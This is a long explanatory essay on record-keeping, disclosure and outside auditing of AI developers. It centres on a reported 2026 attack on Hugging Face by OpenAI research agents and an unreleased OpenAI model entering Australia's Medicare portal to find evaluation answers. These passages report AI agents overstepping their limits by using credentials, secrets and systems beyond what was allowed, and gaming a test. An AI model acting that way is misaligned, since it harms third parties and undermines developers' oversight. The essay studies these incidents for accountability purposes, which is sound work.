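On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents from either company's records alone.

OpenAI found the link while investigating a seemingly unrelated alert on 19 July about activity in its own research systems. It discovered that the agents had been using an account on an outside storage service. Files from the account contained Hugging Face credentials, the secret strings that give access to a system. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two in response to the July attack.

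Credentials make good identifiers because they are so long and random that two companies would practically never find the same one by coincidence. The companies can also compare hashes instead of the credentials themselves. But a match does not prove that there was only one intruder, because some of the credentials the agents used were openly available on the internet and someone else could have found them too. OpenAI therefore says the match makes it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident.

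Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its own investigation, the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Together with the credentials, these made a coincidence very unlikely. Hugging Face's records were a valuable check on what OpenAI had found in its own systems because OpenAI had no control over them and the agents had no control over most of them.

### The investigators' terms of access

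OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and their behaviour. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that agents could read 956 stored secrets during that compromise. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behaviour.

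They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no access to the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not test how it would behave in different circumstances. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model.

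OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning text, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free computing services for the analysis.

Jackson and Ford call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Mother Jones doubts that the study was complete, given the six days on site and the reliance on AI agents. Incentives are also a problem, because a company that chooses the questions, controls the data and decides whether to invite investigators back can influence a report without editing it.

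Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. Apart from the redactions pointed out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, according to a statement on the first page. They also note that OpenAI was forthcoming, extended the original two days to six, and supplied the larger dataset after they objected to gaps in the smaller one. METR told the press that the arrangement set an "excellent precedent", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

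The defence is fairly convincing for the questions that the investigators were allowed to ask. They tested the data for gaps, published the results and got more data as a result, which a company intent on hiding the attack would hardly have allowed. The defence does not help with questions outside the investigation's scope, such as whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Readers cannot judge that allegation from the seven questions and the transcripts from one week in July.

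Readers can check only part of what the two reports describe. Forlini observes that OpenAI's report omits the agents' exact prompt and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Readers need the prompt to judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents what they were not allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues say only that the instructions restricted each agent to one intended flaw and warned that the agent would fail if it used another approach.

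State officials can seek records without a company's invitation. In the week of the two reports, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Axios reports that attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. OpenAI has since agreed to longer outside assessments, including one by the research organisation Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the terms of the Apollo assessment let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

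## Legal duties to keep records, and the limits set by privacy and secrecy

OpenAI still had most of the July transcripts when outside investigators asked for them, but it could have refused to hand them over. Laws in the European Union and three American states require developers to keep certain records and show some of them to officials. These laws mostly cover documents about a model, such as test summaries and risk assessments, and rarely cover transcripts. But privacy law and promises to customers often require developers to delete data.

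### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or control medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to work out which events those are. The article does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

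The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The log must contain the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, a log with only these entries contains the times the system was running but not the image it failed to match. A complete log would have to include the faces of everyone who walked past the camera.

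Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation includes test logs and signed test reports. An official who investigates a complaint a year after the event may therefore find a full record of the tests before release but no record of what the system did to the person who complained. Authorities can demand the logs that still exist, but the public has no general right to see them.

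These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to the wording of Article 12.

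Providers still have to turn that wording into software. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging every answer the system gives and assigning identifiers to datasets and training runs, so that engineers can trace a bad answer back to the data behind it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear responsibility or from a person not exercising oversight. This is a plausible reading of a vague article, but no authority has yet had a chance to enforce it.

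A technical standard would give providers a firmer answer. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, had reached its final draft by September 2026. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a provider meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following a final draft does not create this presumption.

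### General-purpose models and internal use

The model behind a chatbot falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not defer them (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026). Providers must document how they trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others, sets a five-year retention period for incident records.

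It is less clear whether these rules cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. They apply to models placed on the EU market, and the act excludes research, testing and development before that point. A developer that never releases a model would therefore probably have no duty to report an incident involving it. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer that later releases the model may have to account for risks that arose before release. The July attack is hard to classify because the agents ran mostly on an unreleased model and partly on a released one. Even for a released model, the act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to harm such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights.

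### Three American state laws

American state laws explicitly cover internal use. The first, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect in January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

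All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

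| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must retain | Text it redacted from published documents, for five years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years after |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
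| What the public sees of incidents | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description, but it need not include logs. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

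The rules on frameworks, incidents and audits do not specifically require a developer to keep transcripts, checkpoints or training logs. Suppose the 500 requests in the refusal test concerned biological weapons. The developer could publish the 98% result in its summary and delete the model's answers the next day. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would be illegal, but the state would struggle to prove it false without the answers.

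New York enacted a stronger rule but replaced it before it took effect. The version the governor signed in December 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual audit and access for state officials to unredacted safety protocols. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, that replaced this version.

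Illinois lets auditors see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict what they note down, copy or take away. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the report. Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests. Legislators therefore apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the act does not explain how.

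### Reasons to delete or withhold

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and often about other people's. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. A developer therefore can't easily justify keeping every conversation in case one matters to a future investigation.

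The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it. This right doesn't cover data that EU or national law requires the company to keep, or data needed for legal claims. The six-month minimum in the AI Act would therefore justify keeping a high-risk system's logs for that long, but a developer that wants to keep them for ten years needs another reason.

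Business customers such as hospitals and law firms often want more than this. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store their requests or the model's answers after responding. If the model gives a harmful answer, the only record is the customer's, and the provider has no copy to check it against.

Developers also withhold records to protect trade secrets. A competitor could learn from a full training log which data sources and methods worked, and could save months by avoiding the experiments that failed. All three state laws allow developers to redact trade secrets, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

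A complete store of records is also a target for attackers. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. Test records can themselves be dangerous. In the refusal test, the ten answers that an investigator most needs to read contain harmful instructions from the model.

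### The New York Times v. OpenAI

These interests conflicted in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over using its articles to train models, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely than other users to delete their conversations, which would destroy evidence.

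On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The data included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users and most business customers who connected their software to OpenAI's models, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts.

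OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users. Some users tried to join the case, and one called the order a mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang refused to let them join, and rejected that description because a private company was keeping the data for a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

In October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement to end the order. It released OpenAI from preserving new conversations after 26 September, except those from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

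The parties also disagreed about which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed searching the sample itself and providing only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld this decision on 5 January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access adequately protected users, who had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

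The sample ends six months before the preservation order began, so it contains none of the conversations that the order saved. It also lacks the conversations that users had deleted before then. If the news organisations were right about who deletes their chats, this could distort the result considerably. Suppose 2% of all conversations reproduced an article, and users deleted half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The share among the surviving conversations would be

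(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

A sample of 20 million conversations would have a sampling error of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the estimate would still be little more than half the true figure. An order to keep everything from now on can't correct this, because it doesn't bring back older data.

### Keeping less and still having evidence

A developer can delete transcripts after a short period unless an incident triggers a hold, which suspends deletion of the relevant records. This exposes far fewer people than keeping everything, but the period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice an incident. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July 2026. If it had kept transcripts for 30 days, it would still have had the record of the attack, but it would have lost the transcripts from late May, when a team first saw an agent using a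 message board. Keeping them for six months would have preserved both. Because the developer decides when to declare an incident, an outsider might prefer a hold that begins automatically with every serious alert.

Encryption with a split key lets a developer keep transcripts that nobody can read alone. Suppose the key is a number *s*, and any two of three parties (the developer, a regulator and an independent custodian) should be able to recover it. The software picks a random number *a* and gives party *x* the share

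f(x) = s + ax.

If *s* is 42 and *a* is 7, the shares are 49, 56 and 63. The regulator, with 56, and the custodian, with 63, subtract one from the other to get *a* = 7. They then calculate 56 − 2 × 7 = 42. The regulator's share alone would fit many keys, such as 40 with *a* = 8. (Real systems use the remainders left after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.)

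The software must erase the complete key after dividing it, or the developer could still read everything. The main drawback is that nobody routinely reads the transcripts, so patterns in them go unnoticed. The record also becomes unreadable if two of the three parties lose their shares of the key.

If the transcripts cannot leave the developer, outsiders can read them on its premises, as the Illinois act allows. They see the original text, but a court or another expert can't check their reading later without going back to the developer. The outsiders could be allowed to take away a hash of each file they read, so that a court could check whether the developer later produced the same file.

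A developer can also redact part of an entry. If it made a separate commitment to each field, it could reveal the time, the model and the score but withhold the message. The reader could confirm that the visible fields were unchanged, but not check that the score was right, because the score depends on the hidden message.

### A hash that outlives its content

A tamper-evident log can remain verifiable after the contents of an entry are deleted. Suppose entry 6 in a log of eight contains a customer's conversation, and the customer asks for it to be erased. The developer deletes the conversation and keeps only its hash, L6. The hashes above it in the tree are computed from L6, not directly from the text, so the published root stays the same and a verifier can still check the other seven entries.

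The remaining hash shows that the log had a sixth entry when the developer published the root. It also prevents the developer from later presenting a different text as the original. A customer who kept an exact copy can still prove that it matches the entry.

The hash also can't show why the conversation is gone, so a developer could delete an embarrassing entry and falsely cite a privacy request. Developers should therefore record each deletion in a new entry with the date, the reason and the person who approved it, and keep proof of the request under restricted access.

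If the deleted text was short and easy to guess, such as a telephone number, a plain hash would not protect the customer's privacy. The developer should therefore log a commitment instead, and delete its random string along with the text. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that this comes close to erasure but did not say the two were equivalent.

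If the developer deletes the random string, the customer can no longer prove that their copy is genuine. The developer could avoid this by giving the customer the string as a receipt at the time of the conversation. The customer could then decide whether to keep the evidence, and the developer would have neither the text nor a way to test guesses about it.

For the refusal test, the developer could even delete the ten harmful answers, provided the test was bitwise reproducible and the developer kept the checkpoint, the requests, the settings and the random strings. A regulator could then generate the answers again and compare them with the commitments in the log. The comparison fails if the second run differs by even one character. This method also doesn't work for a customer's erased conversation, because the developer had to delete the customer's messages, which are needed as inputs.

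## From a verified record to accountability

Suppose the regulator regenerates the ten harmful answers and matches each one to its commitment in the log. It now knows what the model did, but it may have no power to delay the release, fine the developer or even publish what it found. People who call for better records usually hope that they will make AI developers accountable. That hope depends on six premises:

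1. The developer records the events that matter.
2. The record is sound: its entries were true when written, and nobody has changed them unnoticed.
3. An independent party can get it.
4. That party can understand it.
5. What it shows bears on safety.
6. Someone can act on the result.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, a developer could put every log entry in a Merkle tree, pay for five witnesses, and still not be accountable to anyone if no outsider has the right to read the entries.

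### What technology can supply

| Premise | What technology can supply | What people and institutions have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded | Automatic logging | A decision beforehand about which events matter |
| Record sound | Hashes, repeated runs, proofs, attested chips | Witnesses and custodians outside the developer's control |
| Access | Ways to answer a question without revealing the weights | A law, contract or court order that obliges the developer to answer |
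| Understanding | Search programs and AI readers | Experts with enough time, and staff who can explain what they did |
| Relevance to safety | Little | A sensible choice of tests |
| Action | Automatic blocks on a few well-defined actions | Someone with the power to stop, fine or sue |

Technology helps more with keeping a record sound than with deciding what belongs in it. In a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a group of hospitals uses a language model to draft doctors' visit notes, and patients with abnormal test results start getting late follow-up. To find out whether the drafts contributed to the delays, reviewers need to know how often doctors accepted drafts almost unedited, which even a complete log of the model's outputs would not show.

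Understanding a large record can also cost more than outsiders can afford. In October 2026 OpenAI was using about 7,000 GPUs to search some 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search cost over $500,000 a day, more than the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used in six days.

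A sound, accessible and well-understood record may still cover the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Similarly, a perfect record of the refusal test would not show what the model did inside the company a month earlier.

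### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into a web portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and accessed non-public statistics. OpenAI said the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and reached no personal health records. The company learnt of the access in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

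Government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that someone at OpenAI had noted the breach by 12 August. OpenAI took 55 days to notice the breach and another 29 to email Australian officials. The officials missed the email on the day it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had a record of the event, since it found the access two months later, and nothing made public suggests that anyone had tampered with the record. But apparently nobody at the company read that part of it until August. Nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened, so nobody there could ask for the record. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might in principle have found the intrusion in its own logs, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not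 have been discovered" without the email.

So the access premise failed for 84 days. During the last 29, the premise about action also failed, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and could have told the victim. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learnt to inform people even when its information is partial.

A 72-hour reporting duty like those of New York and Illinois, counted from 12 August, would have shortened the delay by 26 days, while better hashes would not have shortened it at all. However, the two states' definitions would probably not have covered this incident. A reporting duty also needs a recipient who is watching for the report, and a general inbox does not ensure that anyone is.

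OpenAI changed its conduct once the facts reached people with some power. Kwon apologised to the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and promised immediate notification in future. The Straits Times reports that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The inquiry's influence had limits, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI has said it would welcome.

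### Frontier AI Auditing

The fullest plan for supplying the missing institutions is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It proposes that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and judge their practices against the companies' own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which offered a range of mechanisms rather than a plan for an auditing profession.

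The auditors would examine the whole company. They would see the insides of models, the training process, how the company divides computing power among projects, and the records of its safety decisions, and they would interview staff. Especially sensitive material could go to a few members of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. The audit would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that got into the Medicare portal.

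Audits can support very different degrees of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system. They recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers.
- At level 2, auditors get more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
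- At level 3, auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes. Nobody can yet do this.
- At level 4, auditors can rule out deception large enough to affect their conclusions. This is also beyond current technology and organisations.

In the refusal test, a level-1 auditor could find scoring mistakes in the 500 answers but would probably have to take the developer's word that there were no other runs. A level-2 auditor might ask staff about other runs and look for them in the computing records. Only a level-4 auditor could rule out a determined effort to hide one, and would need tools such as attested chips and reliable compute accounting to do so.

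Each audit finding should also state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Brundage and colleagues note that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If the developer loosened a filter the day after the refusal test, the 98% would no longer count as an audited figure.

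The paper is less definite about who would pay. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between the industry and audit work. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund a separate check on the quality of audits. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do this auditing.

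### What companies had put in place by December 2026

Developers promised something similar in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The one-page accord leaves legislation for later. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

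| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Accredited independent auditors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | An external auditor for each company |
| What they examine | The whole company | Risks, incidents and practices | An agreed question for each group | Whether controls and monitoring work |
| Who reads the findings | The public in summary, boards in full, sometimes regulators | The public, after narrow redactions | The public, after redactions | A committee of the company's board |
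| Who can order a change | The company, and regulators where the law allows | Anthropic | OpenAI | The board committee |
| State in early December | A proposal | Under way since October | Agreed in November | Auditor due by 31 December |

Anthropic went furthest in giving outside evaluators access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the METR team has company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

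According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report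 mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which may be the most important thing for an evaluator to check.

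OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly which conditions limited its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know what remains unconfirmed.

Access to staff also depends on whether employees feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whoever is right, remaining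 employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

Progress on the accord was slower. On 3 December its signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord.

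### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider with access to internal data can contribute. In a project that began before the embedded arrangement, METR studied this data for about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

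Anthropic had published its own account in August, saying that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. METR also read the private version. In that version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to the commentator Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

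Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable for a report on AI R&D acceleration, but a company could use it to withhold almost any technical detail. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers can judge how much they are taking on trust.

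### The sceptics' case

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's article *Seeing without knowing* (2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If people learn about misconduct and nothing follows, the disclosure achieves little and may make them more cynical. Another is that an organisation can hide an important fact by releasing so much material that nobody finds it. A third is that people can see the inside of a system without understanding how it behaves.

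Sceptics can find good evidence in the events of 2026. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and could have stopped the test, but let it continue. If insiders did not act on what they saw, outsiders with less access and no authority may achieve even less.

Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations but could do little of its current work if AI companies stopped inviting it. Other auditors have closer ties to the companies. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, although evaluators have argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. OpenAI reportedly considered buying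 Goodfire for over $5 billion before hiring it as an assessor.

Record-keeping can also become a formality. Staff who must complete a form before every release will learn which answers get it through, and the company can later point to the form as proof of care. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Records can also shift blame to lower-level staff. If a log names the engineer on duty who let a test continue, managers may blame that engineer for a decision that resulted from understaffing and a tight schedule.

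The best reply is that authorities with legal power still need evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies and is expected to compel testimony and documents, and California has sued OpenAI. Their cases will be weak if the transcripts are gone or nobody can tell which model was running. Sceptics can accept this and still object to spending years on better logs before anyone has a right to read them.

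### What financial audit shows

Financial audit is the closest precedent for letting outsiders read a company's secrets and publish a conclusion. The law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and investors rely on the audit without seeing the books. The company usually pays the auditor, which can make the auditor reluctant to challenge it. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for the energy company Enron as from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the PCAOB, a board that inspects auditors. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for an "auditor of auditors".

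The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion it had reported as bank deposits turned out not to exist. For years, its auditor had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without getting confirmation directly from the bank. The audit had a legal basis and the auditor had full access, but it did not compare the company's record with an independent one. An auditor who accepts an AI developer's list of test runs without checking it against computing records would make the same mistake.

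A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

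The comparison with accounting fails in one important respect, because accountants can add up money and have standards that define a misstatement, while AI auditors have no agreed unit of safety. The dispute over how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows how far apart two defensible figures can be. Randomly assigning auditors would require a large pool of them, but only a handful of groups can do this work today, and a developer has to trust each of them with its secrets. New laws in California create a process for validating AI auditors, which might enlarge the pool.

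### What flight recorders show

The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. After a crash, a public investigator takes charge of the recorders, and the airline can't choose the investigator or edit the report. Recorders from two crashed Boeing 737 MAX aircraft showed that the same software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. All six premises held in this case, the last one because an authority had the power to ground aircraft.

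Aviation also has gaps in its records. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit recorder overwrote the relevant audio before anyone saved it, because it kept only the last two hours. Boeing could not find any record of its staff removing the panel at the factory.

AI records are harder to use than flight recorder data for two reasons. Unlike a plane crash, an AI accident can go unnoticed, as the Medicare intrusion did for 55 days, so somebody has to read the records to discover it. An agent's reasoning text also may not describe what led to its actions, while engineers agree on what a flight recorder's altitude or speed readings mean.

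A third difference is that international rules define the purpose of an aviation accident investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame. This makes pilots and mechanics more willing to speak openly, so separating investigation from punishment accounts for some of aviation's safety. AI developers could ask for the same protection, which would be easier to justify for an engineer who reports a mistake than for a company that waits a month to tell a victim.

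### Whether records change behaviour

Evidence from AI companies is limited. Ojewale and colleagues support their proposal with a working prototype and two imagined cases. These can show that an audit trail is feasible, but not that it changes anyone's behavior. OpenAI changed its practices after the summer of 2026, but it was also facing lawsuits, hearings and a lot of bad press, so nobody can tell how much the records contributed.

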